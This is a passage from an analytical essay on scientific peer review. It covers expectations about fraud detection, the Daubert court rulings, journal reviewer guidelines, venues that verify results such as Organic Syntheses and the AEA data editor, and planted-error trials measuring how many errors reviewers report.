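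In an editorial, the *New England Journal of Medicine* told Congress that biomedical researchers were "willing and able" to police themselves. LaFollette found that most editors and publishers said nothing in public, and journals that had printed fraudulent work appeared as victims of devious authors. So the reassurances came mainly from scientific leaders, who did not run the journals and could not make promises for them.

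Meanwhile, people outside the journals wanted more protection against fraud. In 1989 Hendrik Edelman, of Rutgers University, told a meeting of scholarly publishers that they should guarantee "fraud-free" products, given what subscriptions cost. Other librarians supported him. That May, a column in The Christian Science Monitor, *Stop End Runs Around Research Safeguards*, listed review before publication among science's "traditional safeguards against fraud and error". *Nature* had required such review for only 16 years, and *The Lancet* for 13.

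### Honest errors and the scientific record

Horbach and Halffman find that people now expect peer review to ensure that research is accurate and of good quality, to rank published work, to treat authors fairly, and to keep the record free of fraud. Editors and publishers have objected to the last expectation since the 1980s, but it is hard to separate from the first, because a study with invented patients is also invalid. In her 2001 book on editorial peer review, for example, A. C. Weller wrote that the strength of peer review lay in the effort of many researchers to keep invalid work out of print. A few paragraphs later, she explained that she had not discussed fraud because reviewers and editors have limited ability to identify it.

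Some journals were using peer review to look for honest mistakes well before the fraud hearings. From the 1960s a number of them, mainly in medicine and psychology, appointed statistical reviewers because surveys had shown that published articles often contained unsound analyses. But the practice spread slowly, and a 1985 survey of journals and publishers found that only a very small proportion paid specific attention to statistics in review.

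Horbach and Halffman note that a reviewer who can't detect invented data may still notice exaggerated conclusions or an inappropriate test, and that a journal can use software to look for copied text or manipulated images. They therefore think it is reasonable to expect more of the whole review process than of any one reviewer. This seems right, but it also means a journal can improve its record on fraud without its reviewers getting any better at finding errors.

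Horbach and Halffman think these demands come from a change in how people regard the literature. People used to see it as a library of reports. If a paper was wrong, somebody published a reply, and both stayed on the shelf. Now they see it as a database of facts, from which somebody has to remove false entries. This change would help explain why errors that earlier readers tolerated now look like failures of review. Researchers who pool the results of many papers also have practical reasons to want false results removed, since these can distort their totals even if a rebuttal exists elsewhere. The *Monthly Review* took the library view of the Royal Society's papers in 1754. The journals that left Breuning's articles in place were in effect still treating the literature as a library, though probably because they feared lawsuits.

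### Peer review in court

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, American judges had to judge how much a peer-reviewed publication proves. The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. Before trial, the courts had to decide whether the plaintiffs' scientific experts could give evidence. Haack follows the case through four rulings.

In 1989 the trial court ruled against the plaintiffs, stressing that no published study had found a statistically significant association between the drug and birth defects. Two years later an appeals court agreed, and Judge Alex Kozinski described normal peer review as "one of the hallmarks of reliable scientific investigation".

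When the case reached the Supreme Court, Daryl Chubin and others submitted a brief that disputed this view of publication. They argued that peer review was designed to provide "a common and convenient starting point for scientific debate", and that publication in a reviewed journal was no assurance that the data or analyses were true, accurate or reliable. Editors have to save money and publish on schedule, so mistakes are inevitable. A paper may also be rejected ten or twenty times before a journal accepts it. Chubin and colleagues thought that American law reviews, whose editors are students, were more rigorous in some respects, because the students check every citation and footnote. They wrote in support of the plaintiffs, who needed the court to give publication less weight, but their brief is still an early and unusually explicit statement of the claim that review was never meant to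 establish correctness.

The Supreme Court partly agreed with them in 1993. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that publication did not necessarily correlate with reliability, and that some well-grounded new theories might not yet have appeared in journals. But he also wrote that scrutiny by the scientific community "increases the likelihood that substantive flaws in methodology will be detected". He concluded that judges should treat peer-reviewed publication as "a relevant, though not dispositive" consideration, along with factors such as whether anyone had tested the theory and how often the technique gave wrong results.

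The case then returned to Kozinski, who accepted in 1995 that publication was no guarantee. He still thought that acceptance by a reputable journal was a significant sign that research met "at least the minimal criteria of good science". His view of publication had moved from something like verification to something like Polanyi's minimum standard. None of the plaintiffs' experts had published their work on Bendectin in a scientific journal, and the plaintiffs lost again.

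Haack agrees with nearly everything Blackmun wrote about science but thinks it gives judges little help. Her main complaint is that he used "peer review" in two senses. The narrow sense is journal review before publication, and the broad sense also includes scrutiny after publication. His remark about detecting flaws is most convincing in the broad sense, but a judge can more easily find out whether a paper passed review in the narrow sense. A court also cannot wait for the broad kind. The science in a lawsuit is usually still in dispute, and judges cannot predict which claims will survive when scientists themselves cannot.

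Haack adds that reliability is a matter of degree, whereas a judge must either admit testimony or exclude it. Blackmun did not say how reliable testimony had to be. Some courts have since admitted testimony without peer-reviewed work behind it, because he said publication was not essential. Others have excluded testimony that had such work behind it, citing his statement that publication did not guarantee reliability. One federal court decided that fingerprint identification was subject to peer review because a second examiner could compare the same prints. Haack thinks this stretches the term unreasonably.

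A Florida appeals court went furthest in relying on reviewers. In 1998 it conceded that numerous peer-reviewed studies might still have flaws, but held that their publication "alleviates the necessity of thorough judicial scrutiny" when a judge decides what evidence to admit. The judges treated review as a check that someone else had already made. In 2005 a federal court ruling on the teaching of intelligent design in a Pennsylvania school district noted that one side's experts relied on peer-reviewed literature and the other side's did not. In that case peer review helped define what counts as science, much as one would expect from Baldwin's argument.

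Haack wants judges to ask how a paper came to be published. They could ask whether anyone reviewed it (journals also print invited articles), whether its authors suggested the reviewers, and whether other journals had rejected it. These are good questions, but the answers would show only how carefully the journal chose the paper. To find out whether the result was right, a judge would still need someone to examine the evidence.

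### What editors say review is for

Several editors have said much the same as Chubin. Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, wrote in 2000 that peer review was a crude way of finding out whether a new result was acceptable, not whether it was valid. Charles Jennings, a former editor at *Nature*, wrote there in 2006 that review gives only a minimal assurance of quality, and that the public is wrong to regard it as a stamp of authentication. Kent Anderson argued for filtering over validation in the 2013 Scholarly Kitchen post. In 1991, John Bailar, a former editor of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, argued that editors should consider a paper's originality, importance to readers and fit with the journal's subject.

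In 1994, Jerome Kassirer and Edward Campion, who edited the *New England Journal of Medicine*, took a different view. Horbach and Halffman quote them as describing review as "an intellectual exercise to detect flaws in experimental design, presentation, interpretation" and a study's overall importance. On this description, reviewers arrive at a recommendation by finding flaws, and the editor rejects a manuscript once its flaws add up to a threshold.

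Horton's view and Kassirer and Campion's conflict less than they seem to. A reader can judge everything on their list from the manuscript, and a reviewer who finds no flaws has not shown that the result is valid. But Horton's distinction does not excuse a reviewer for missing an obvious flaw that affects whether the paper is acceptable. The back-pain trial that assigned its tablet by day of the week should fail review on either view.

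Other editors have complained about review in ways that make sense only if they expected it to keep bad work out. Drummond Rennie, an editor at *JAMA*, wrote in 1986 that there seemed to be "no design too warped, no methodology too bungled" to end up in print. In 1997 Richard Smith, editor of the *British Medical Journal*, listed "unable to detect fraud" among the faults of peer review, along with its slowness, cost and bias, which implies that he thought detecting fraud was at least partly a reviewer's job.

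Editors have also narrowed their responsibilities after something went wrong. In November 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a large trial of Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. Its authors had left out three heart attacks among patients taking the drug. Counting them raised the heart-attack rate from 0.4% to 0.5%, against 0.1% among patients taking an older painkiller, naproxen, and contradicted the authors' claim that only patients already at risk had more heart attacks. The missing cases were on a government website by February 2001, and that June a pharmacist, Jennifer Hrachovec, wrote to the journal to ask for a correction. The journal did not print her letter. Its editor, Jeffrey Drazen, said on the radio that August that the journal could not police all the data it printed. The journal published a formal warning about the article in December 2005, more than a year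 after Merck withdrew the drug.

Drazen's defence is fair for the reviewers, who did not have the raw data and could not count heart attacks that the authors had left out. It is weaker for the editors, who had heard about the omission from a reader. It also doesn't cover another problem that was visible in the paper. Merck suggested that the difference in heart attacks arose because naproxen protected the heart, but an official at the US drug regulator noted that no controlled trial supported this theory. Gregory Curfman, the journal's executive editor, later testified that neither its reviewers nor its editors had questioned the theory.

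Haack found a simpler error in the same journal, in an article on diet supplements that later featured in a lawsuit. A table listed one patient as having no pre-existing conditions, but the text on the same page described an autopsy that had found coronary artery disease. A reviewer could have seen the conflict without the patient's records. But a reviewer judging only whether the study was interesting and credible might not have compared the table with the text, and a tired reviewer who was looking for errors might not have either.

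### What researchers expect

Most researchers disagree with the editors who disclaim fraud detection. In 2009 the British charity Sense About Science surveyed about 4,000 researchers and found that 79% thought peer review should detect fraud, but only 33% thought it could. So at least 46% wanted review to detect fraud but doubted that it could. They may have been stating an ideal, not saying they would blame a reviewer who missed fraud. For plagiarism the figures were 81% and 38%, but these are dated because by 2018 most journals were using software to look for copied text.

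The survey's questions about fraud and plagiarism don't measure how many researchers expected reviewers to find honest mistakes. It would be odd to expect a reviewer to uncover hidden fabrication but not a faulty design described openly in the paper. Still, some respondents may have thought that fraud is serious enough to deserve a special effort and that later readers can sort out ordinary mistakes.

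Institutions also rely on peer review. In 1983 an editorial in *Nature* complained that universities had "slipped into the sloppy habit" of letting outside reviewers judge their achievements. In 2011 a House of Commons committee called peer review "crucial to the reputation and reliability of scientific research", but also reported "little solid evidence on its efficacy". A university that promotes somebody for publishing in reviewed journals gets an opinion on the work from people who know the field, without learning whether anyone has checked the results. It may also have little incentive to pay for its own check.

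Baldwin thinks researchers are frustrated with peer review partly because they ask too much of it, and that they undervalue what it does for their independence, which is again in dispute. In a 2026 talk, she described how the Trump administration had dismissed scientists from federal grant panels, put political appointees in charge of agencies' grants, and demanded that journal editors document how they promote "acceptance of competing viewpoints". American scientists thus have the same reason as in 1975 to present peer review as the only proper way to judge research, and they will probably win more support by calling it a safeguard than a rough first filter.

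## What are reviewers told to check today, and which venues verify results?

Reviewers are more likely to follow the instructions that come with a manuscript than an editor's published views on what review is for, but many journals have given them little instruction. *A scoping review on biomedical journal peer review guides for reviewers* (Song, Ang and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which only 41 of 116 health research journals had instructions for reviewers online. Patel cites another survey, in which 56% of reviewers said they lacked guidance on how to review. The instructions that do exist are specific enough to test the claim that journals ask reviewers only whether a paper is relevant and plausible.

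### Validity and importance

The claim best fits the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow. ICMJE (2026) last updated them in January. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* tells reviewers to keep manuscripts confidential, respond promptly, comment politely and declare conflicts of interest, but not what to look for. The committee concedes that the value of peer review is "widely debated", and says it helps editors decide which manuscripts suit their journals. It tells editors to base those decisions on a paper's relevance, originality, quality and contribution to evidence about important questions. "Quality" presumably includes sound methods, but the committee leaves the details to each journal.

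The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, is a little more definite. In its *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017), COPE asks reviewers to comment on the "quality and rigour" of the work. If missing analyses make a paper unclear, reviewers should explain which ones would help and which are essential to support the paper's claims. COPE does not ask reviewers to judge importance, though it expects them to follow the instructions of journals that do.

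Selective journals usually ask reviewers about both validity and importance. In a 2016 editorial, *Paving the way toward better peer review*, *Nature Communications* said it wanted reviewers to evaluate a study's technical aspects and potential impact, and to assess carefully whether the data supported the main conclusions. Rockefeller University Press, which publishes the *Journal of Cell Biology*, asks in its *Reviewer guidelines* for comments on conceptual advance and broad interest as well as technical rigour and statistical analysis.

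From its launch in 2006, the journal *PLOS ONE* wanted reviewers to recommend acceptance or rejection on soundness alone, and to leave novelty and relevance to readers. Horbach and Halffman explain that this made room for replications and negative results, and gave authors less reason to exaggerate. *BMJ Open* and *SAGE Open* adopted the same model. By 2013 *PLOS ONE* was publishing over 30,000 articles a year, and its reviews were taking much longer than at the start. The criteria in its *Guidelines for Reviewers* include a high technical standard for experiments and statistics, and conclusions that the data support. The advice on writing a review now begins with the question of how significant the paper's claims are for the discipline, but the criteria give an editor no grounds to reject a paper for lack of significance. *PLOS Biology*, from the same publisher, is selective, and its *Reviewer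 guidelines* require valid research that is also exceptionally original, important to its field and interesting to scientists outside it.

A journal can stop judging importance and still keep peer review, which suggests that reviewers assess more than importance. *PLOS ONE* also offers registered reports, in which reviewers assess the methods before the authors collect any data. Under this format, reviewers of the back-pain trial could have objected to the Monday-and-Wednesday rule while the doctors could still change it. Horbach and Halffman date this format to 2013, when the journal *Cortex* introduced it.

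Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do. In its guidelines, NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks reviewers to assess quality, clarity, significance and originality. Quality means that the paper is technically sound, its methods are appropriate and its claims are well supported. Significance includes whether other people are likely to use the ideas. For papers whose main contribution is a proof, the primary criterion is whether the claims are correct.

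The American Meteorological Society (AMS) comes closest to explicitly asking reviewers to look for errors. It asks them whether a paper is "free of errors in logic" and whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. It also asks them to distinguish an author's errors from differences of opinion, the distinction Whewell and Lubbock argued over in the 1830s, and suggests that they list any fatal flaws first. For opinion essays in two of its journals, the AMS says it relies on reviewers to ensure that what it publishes is scientifically accurate.

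These are only a few venues, but the pattern across medicine is similar. Song and colleagues collected 1,811 checklist items from publications and websites that advise biomedical reviewers. About 30% concerned methods, compared with 3.8% for significance or relevance and 1.2% for originality. The total somewhat overstates what journals ask of reviewers because it includes 378 items from the EQUATOR Network, whose checklists set out what authors should report. Leaving out all the websites hardly changes the proportions (28.9% for methods and 4.4% for significance or relevance). But most of the remaining items come from editorials and tutorials that no reviewer had to follow. The count also doesn't measure how much each item matters, and a paper with sound methods may still be rejected as unimportant.

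Editors interviewed for *Journal editors' perspectives on the roles and tasks of peer reviewers* gave similar answers. They mentioned the soundness of the methodology more often than anything else they wanted reviewers to appraise in a manuscript.

The claim is therefore wrong about most of these instructions. A *PLOS ONE* reviewer who didn't object to the Monday-and-Wednesday rule would have failed to do what the journal asked. A defender of the claim could reply that reviewers still answer a question about methods by reading the paper and forming an opinion, and that nobody has asked them to establish that the result is right. The instructions on data, code and proofs mostly support that reply.

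### Data, code and proofs

Journals ask reviewers whether a paper's materials are available more often than whether those materials produce the reported results. F1000Research, which publishes papers before reviewing them, asks whether all the source data are available. PLOS ONE asks whether the authors have deposited their data and described their methods in enough detail for others to reproduce the experiments. AMS makes it optional for reviewers to check that links to data and software work and lead to what the authors describe. A reviewer could answer all of these questions about the back-pain trial without noticing the zeros in its spreadsheet.

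COPE tells reviewers to read any supplementary data files thoroughly and to find out at the start whether the journal expects them to review raw data. It also tells reviewers who suspect misconduct to inform the editor and not investigate by themselves. ICMJE makes editors responsible for giving reviewers everything relevant to the evaluation, and notes that journals have very different rules about data. Some have an independent biostatistician analyse a trial's data before accepting the paper, while others only ask the authors to say whether the data are available. *Nature Communications* asked authors to deposit data where possible, and sent reviewers a mandatory checklist covering statistics, experimental design and reproducibility.

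NeurIPS reviewers may have more to work with. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS encourages authors to upload their code to help reviewers assess the work, and says that ideally the code should run. Authors must also complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility. The main text is limited to nine pages, but proofs can go in an appendix of any length. Reviewers of theory papers "are not expected to verify every line", but they should examine the core arguments closely enough to be highly confident in the results, which is more than judging plausibility but less than verification. Reviewers had from 29 May to 25 June to finish, and they usually have several papers each. *PLOS ONE* asks for a review within 10 days.

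A reviewer can sometimes expose a hidden error by asking a question. *From novice to expert*, a guide to preparing a review, advises reviewers in one line to check that authors report how they handled missing data. The check takes a few minutes. If a reviewer had asked about missing data in the back-pain trial, the authors might have gone back to the spreadsheet and found the zeros themselves.

Reviewers cannot freely pass such checks to an AI model. RUP bars them from uploading manuscripts to models that train on user input, which it says rules out most public models. ICMJE tells reviewers to get the journal's permission before using AI, and NeurIPS forbids them from sharing submissions with models it has not approved. All three are concerned about confidentiality, and RUP adds that only human reviewers can be directly accountable for a review.

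### The form of the verdict

Besides answering a journal's questions, the reviewer usually has to give an overall judgment. AMS wants the review to begin with one of five recommendations, from "accept as is" to transferring the paper to another journal. COPE says a journal may ask for a recommendation to accept, revise or reject, which should match the reviewer's comments. *Nature Communications* likewise wanted any recommendation to the editor to match the reviewer's comments to the authors. ICMJE prescribes no form of verdict and says a journal need not follow the reviewers' advice.

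*PLOS ONE* separates its questions more than most journals do. Its reviewers answer four questions about whether the paper is technically sound, whether the statistical analysis is appropriate, whether the data are available and whether the English is intelligible. They choose from options such as "yes", "no" and "I don't know", and can then add comments. If a reviewer answers "I don't know" to the statistics question, the editor can look for someone who does know. COPE similarly tells reviewers who have assessed only part of a manuscript to say which parts they assessed.

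The 2025 NeurIPS form asked reviewers to rate quality, clarity, significance and originality separately, then give the paper an overall score from 1 to 6 and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. A confidence of 3 meant that the reviewer was "fairly confident" but had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details. The conference thus expected some reviewers to recommend a decision without carefully checking the details, and it let them report this.

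Separate questions can also cause problems. Elsevier tried a set of them at 23 journals, and *Structured peer review* reports that "yes" meant the manuscript was fine on most questions but needed work on three others. The researchers reworded those three and recommended a shorter set of eight, two for each main part of a paper. Even a well-designed form only makes the reviewer consider each part. Unless someone has repeated the calculations, a "yes" on the statistics is an opinion based on reading the paper.

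### Journals that repeat the work

A few journals do repeat the work before publishing it. *Organic Syntheses*, founded in 1921, publishes instructions for making chemical compounds. It prints a procedure only after chemists in an editor's laboratory have carried it out. They follow the authors' text and compare their yield and purity with what the authors reported. If the procedure fails, they consult the authors, and the editors reject it if it still does not work. Each published procedure names the people who checked it.

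The journal has rejected roughly one submission in ten because the checkers could not reproduce the result, according to figures its editors published in 2016. The chemists who submitted these procedures knew that somebody would repeat them, so the failure rate could well be higher at ordinary chemistry journals, where nobody does. Checking each paper uses up chemicals and takes many days of skilled work. The editors' laboratories supply much of the labor and materials, and the journal publishes only a few dozen procedures a year. Medical journals could not copy the arrangement, since repeating the back-pain trial would take another 200 patients.

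The American Economic Association appointed the economist Lars Vilhuber as its first data editor, and since 2019 his team has checked the data and code behind papers that the association's journals have conditionally accepted. The team, which includes many Cornell University students, runs the authors' programs and compares the output with the tables and figures in the paper. If a file is missing, a program crashes or a number doesn't match, the authors have to fix the problem before the journal will fully accept the paper. Most authors have to revise their files at least once. When the data are confidential, the team may have to rely on someone with access, or check only the code and its documentation.

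In a 2015 study, the economists Andrew Chang and Phillip Li used authors' own files to try to reproduce the main results of 67 economics papers published without such a check. They succeeded with 22 before asking the authors for help. With help, and leaving out papers whose data or software they could not use, they reproduced 29 of 59. Reviewers and editors had therefore approved many papers whose numbers nobody outside the research team could have regenerated. Missing or incomplete files caused many of the failures, so a result that could not be reproduced was not necessarily wrong.

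A data editor also checks only that the reported numbers come from the authors' data and code, so the back-pain trial would pass with the zeros still in the spreadsheet. Reviewers still have to judge whether the data and the method were any good.

### Image screening and statistical review

Staff at the *Journal of Cell Biology* check images. In 2002, under managing editor Mike Rossner, they began screening the figures in every accepted paper by adjusting the brightness and contrast of each image. This can reveal where somebody has erased a band, pasted in a cell or joined two photographs. Rossner reported that about a quarter of accepted papers had at least one figure that had to be remade because it broke the journal's rules on altering images. Most of the alterations did not affect the paper's conclusions, but in about 1% of accepted papers they did, and the journal withdrew its acceptance.

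These papers had already passed peer review, so reviewers had missed the problems or not looked for them. RUP does not mention image manipulation in its instructions to reviewers, and reviewers could hardly see most of it on an ordinary screen. The screening seems to have worked. In a study published in 2016, Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang searched 20,621 papers from 40 journals for duplicated images. They found problems in 3.8% of all papers but in only 0.3% of those from the *Journal of Cell Biology*. Authors with something to hide may have avoided a journal known to check, which would also lower its figure. In 2018 Horbach and Halffman found that software for scanning images was still rare in peer review and confined to certain fields.

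Statistical review, which some journals have used since the 1960s, is more common but falls between ordinary review and verification. *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts* says that some journals now retain biostatisticians to do it, but that the practice is not widespread and reviewers often get little guidance. In the interviews with editors, some journals had a statistician review papers by default. Others relied on their ordinary reviewers, which works only if one of them knows statistics. One editor wanted reviewers to look at the statistics because the editor was not strong in the subject.

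The same problem affects other techniques. *New forms of checks and balances are needed to improve research integrity* points out that the average paper has more authors, with a wider range of skills, than it did a decade earlier, while journals still rely on two or three reviewers. It proposes that publishers pay outside specialists to review the technical work. Patel suggests training and accrediting people to review randomised trials, and marking the published trials they have assessed, but concedes that existing training schemes for reviewers have had little effect.

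Some evidence suggests that a specialist helps. The Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* randomly assigned some manuscripts an additional review by a statistician. Erik Cobo and colleagues reported in 2007 that those papers improved more in revision than the others, and that suggesting a reporting checklist to reviewers made no clear difference. But a statistician cannot confirm the averages in the back-pain manuscript without the data. At the journals ICMJE describes, a biostatistician has the data and reanalyses the trial.

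Companies also sell separate checks. Horbach and Halffman describe one company, Research Square, that gave manuscripts a badge for each check they passed, including a statistical check and a figure check. In a pilot with submissions to two medical journals, it reported finding integrity problems much more often than estimates of misconduct would suggest. The company had an interest in finding them, but readers can at least see from the separate badges which checks a manuscript passed.

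### Mathematics

A complete mathematical proof contains everything a referee needs to verify it. Mathematics journals expect referees to do more than judge whether a proof is plausible, and a referee may spend months on a long paper. But referees often concentrate on the new ideas and the steps that look risky, and trust the author with the routine ones.

The limits of having referees check proofs became clear with the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that relied on long computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not certify all of it and had run out of energy. The journal published it anyway. Hales then led a project to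 write the proof in a form that computers could check step by step, which took until 2014. During that work he published a list of errors in the original, none of which invalidated the proof.

Many mathematicians now use a program called Lean to check proofs. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program then checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones, and rejects the proof if any step does not. Readers no longer have to trust the author or a referee that each step is valid. They still have to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, since Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

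In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the eight-dimensional version of Kepler's problem, and the *Annals* published the proof after ordinary refereeing. A group of mathematicians that included Viazovska began translating it into Lean in 2024. They finished in February 2026 with an AI system from the company Math, Inc., which wrote much of the remaining formal proof. The formal proof confirmed the result the referees had accepted. Machine checking is quickly becoming less work for people as AI systems take over the translation. But it has no failure rate to compare with the one in ten at *Organic Syntheses*, because authors generally repair a formal proof until Lean accepts it.

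Venues that verify results give their checkers the evidence, time to use it, and a specific test for each claim, such as whether a procedure gives the reported yield or the code produces the published table. Access to the evidence is not enough on its own. A NeurIPS reviewer with a proof in the appendix has the same materials as the people who wrote Viazovska's proof in Lean, but has a few weeks, several other papers to review, and an overall score to give. Most journals provide none of the three and simply send a volunteer a manuscript and ask for a recommendation.

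This is good evidence that most journals do not expect reviewers to verify results, since an editor who wanted that would be unlikely to set up the job this way. It is not proof, because a journal that wanted verification but could not afford it would set up the job in much the same way. It also doesn't apply to faults like the Monday-and-Wednesday rule, which most of these journals do ask reviewers to look for.

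## How many planted errors do reviewers find?

Most journals ask reviewers whether a paper's methods are sound and whether its evidence supports its conclusions. In planted-error trials, researchers test how well reviewers do this by putting known errors into a manuscript and counting how many each reviewer reports. People who say that peer review misses most errors usually rely on three of these trials, all at medical journals. In each, the average reviewer reported between a quarter and about a third of the major errors. All the errors were visible in the manuscript, like the Monday-and-Wednesday rule in the back-pain trial.

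### Three trials at medical journals

Godlee and colleagues (1998) mainly wanted to know whether reviewers at the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) would do better work if the journal hid the authors' names from them or made them sign their reports. They took a paper that the journal was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers in five groups, one of which did not know about the study. The 221 (53%) who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. The group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, so neither hiding the names nor requiring signatures made a noticeable difference. According to HowStuffWorks, a popular reference site, 16% of the reviewers found nothing and nobody found more than five.

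Richard Smith, who edited the *BMJ* at the time, later made this trial famous but got some of its numbers wrong. According to Times Higher Education, he told a Royal Society conference in 2015 that the journal had sent a 600-word paper to 300 reviewers and that 20% of them spotted no errors. The journal actually sent it to 420 reviewers and heard from 221, of whom 16% spotted none. Six hundred words would also be very short for a research paper. These mistakes do not change the overall finding much. Smith's broader claim in the same talk is harder to defend. He said there was no evidence that review before publication detects errors, but he also gave the median as two errors, which means at least half of the reviewers in the trial reported two or more.

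For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a manuscript about an invented trial of the drug propranolol for migraine, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent it to the reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 of 262 (78%) returned a review, a much higher rate than the *BMJ* got. These reviewers found about a third of the major errors. The manuscript's results did not support its conclusions, but 68% of the reviewers did not notice. *PLOS ONE* and the American Meteorological Society now ask reviewers specifically about this.

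The largest of the three trials tested whether training helps reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, considered 1,256 *BMJ* reviewers and recruited 609 (607 according to their later analysis). They chose three published reports of randomised trials about ways of organising medical care, such as how to keep records, so that no reviewer would need specialist knowledge. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Everyone reviewed one paper at the start, and two of the three groups then received training. Reviewers who stayed in the study reviewed a second paper two or three months later and the third about six months after that. The journal told the reviewers that the papers were part of a study, gave them its usual guidance and three weeks to finish, and did not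 pay them.

The reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) found that reviewers reported biased randomisation, the same kind of fault as the Monday-and-Wednesday rule, more often than any other error in all three papers. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who were willing to see the paper published, with or without changes.

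The increase from 2.58 to 3.0 does not show that reviewers improve with practice. Weaker reviewers were more likely to leave the study, as those who left after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. Many of the remaining reviewers had also received training before they saw the later papers. The untrained group averaged only 2.13 on the second paper, fewer than reviewers had found in the first, so the second paper's errors may have been harder to spot.

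The three trials found similar detection rates, but this is partly luck, because experimenters can raise or lower the rate by choosing easier or harder errors. A rate of 29% describes how these reviewers did on these errors, and nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the mistakes authors make on their own.

### Does training help?

One of the trained groups in the *BMJ* trial attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. The other received similar material by post, with exercises and a CD. On the next paper, the workshop group found 2.96 major errors on average and the postal group 3.14, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. Finding about one more error is a large gain when untrained reviewers find only about two, but the trained reviewers still missed about two-thirds of the major errors. Training also made reviewers more likely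 to recommend rejection, which 92% of the postal group and 84% of the workshop group did, compared with 76% of the untrained group.

Six months later the trained groups still found more major errors, 3.18 and 3.37 against 2.71 in the untrained group, but their lead had shrunk. It was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's starting performance and for the number of comparisons. Editors also rated the reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. On the second paper, the best trained group scored 0.29 points higher than the untrained group, less than the 0.4 points the researchers had decided beforehand would matter to an editor.

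Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reviewed ten randomised trials of training for reviewers at journals and research funders. It concludes that training may slightly increase the number of errors reviewers find, from 2.7 to 3.25 out of nine. Only one trial, with 418 reviewers, contributed to this estimate, and its figures match those for the last paper in the *BMJ* trial, so the estimate is not independent support. Cochrane seems to have read the same data a little more favourably than Schroter and colleagues did, though it rates the evidence as low-certainty. It is more confident in the finding from two other trials that published papers probably became no more complete when journals emailed reviewers to remind them to check items on a reporting checklist.

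The training in these trials was short. Schroter and colleagues noted earlier observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. The training may have helped, or careful people may be more likely to seek it out. Either way, an editor can more easily choose a reviewer who already has those skills than teach them to someone in a day.

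### Errors that reviewers saw but did not report

A reviewer may notice an error but leave it out of the report. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was the reviewer who told the *BMJ* about three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. She did not know that the paper was part of an experiment, and the journal never asked her for more. She thinks many reviewers would write just enough to get a bad paper rejected and then go back to their own work. Schroter and colleagues accepted that some of their reviewers might also have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

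This is a good reason to treat the counts as minimums, but it cannot explain most of the missing errors. If early stopping were the main cause, reviewers who recommended rejection should have reported the fewest errors, because they had the most reason to stop. In Baxt's trial, the 117 reviewers who recommended rejection reported the most, at 39% of the major errors, compared with 30% for the 67 who wanted revisions and 17% for the 15 who recommended acceptance. Presumably many reviewers recommended rejection because they had found more wrong with the paper. But reviewers who ask for revisions have every reason to list all the serious faults, because the authors will mostly fix what the reviews mention, and those in Baxt's trial still left out 70% of the major errors.

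Reviewers might have seen some of those errors and thought them too small to mention. A reviewer and an experimenter can disagree about what counts as major, and they have even more room to disagree about the "weaknesses" on Godlee's list. That defence is less convincing when the missed error was biased randomisation or a conclusion that the results did not support.

Reviewers also look harder at some results than at others. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a note from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a trial by Emerson and colleagues at two orthopaedic journals. They sent each of 210 reviewers one of two versions of a manuscript, which differed only in whether the treatment worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version where the treatment made no difference, and they gave the other version higher marks for its methods, although the methods were identical.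 Perhaps a welcome result made reviewers less suspicious, or those who found the paper dull looked for reasons to reject it. In either case, the number of errors they reported did not depend only on their ability to find them.

Being in an experiment may also have affected how hard the reviewers tried. Schroter and colleagues suggest that reviewers who know they are in a study might try less hard because the paper is not real, or harder because somebody is watching. Some reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the test papers came from published articles. A few assumed that the papers must therefore be good, while others guessed that somebody had tampered with them and looked more carefully. The untrained reviewers spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), well under the three-hour median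 that Barnett and colleagues later found for ordinary reviews. They might have found more errors if they had spent longer.

A reviewer who finds few errors can still give sound advice, as Greenhalgh's review shows. Schroter and colleagues considered their test papers so poor that rejection was the right recommendation. Of the reviewers who completed at least one more review, 70% recommended rejecting the first paper, although they had found fewer than three of its nine major errors on average. Whether such a review has failed depends on what the editor wanted from it.

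### Three reviewers instead of one

An error reaches the editor if any one of a paper's reviewers reports it. Suppose each reviewer has a 2.58/9 chance, or about 29%, of reporting any given major error, independently of the other reviewers. Each then has a 71.3% chance of missing it, and the chance that three reviewers all miss it is 0.713³, or 36%. Together, three reviewers would report about 64% of the errors, which is between five and six of the nine. Two reviewers would report 49%.

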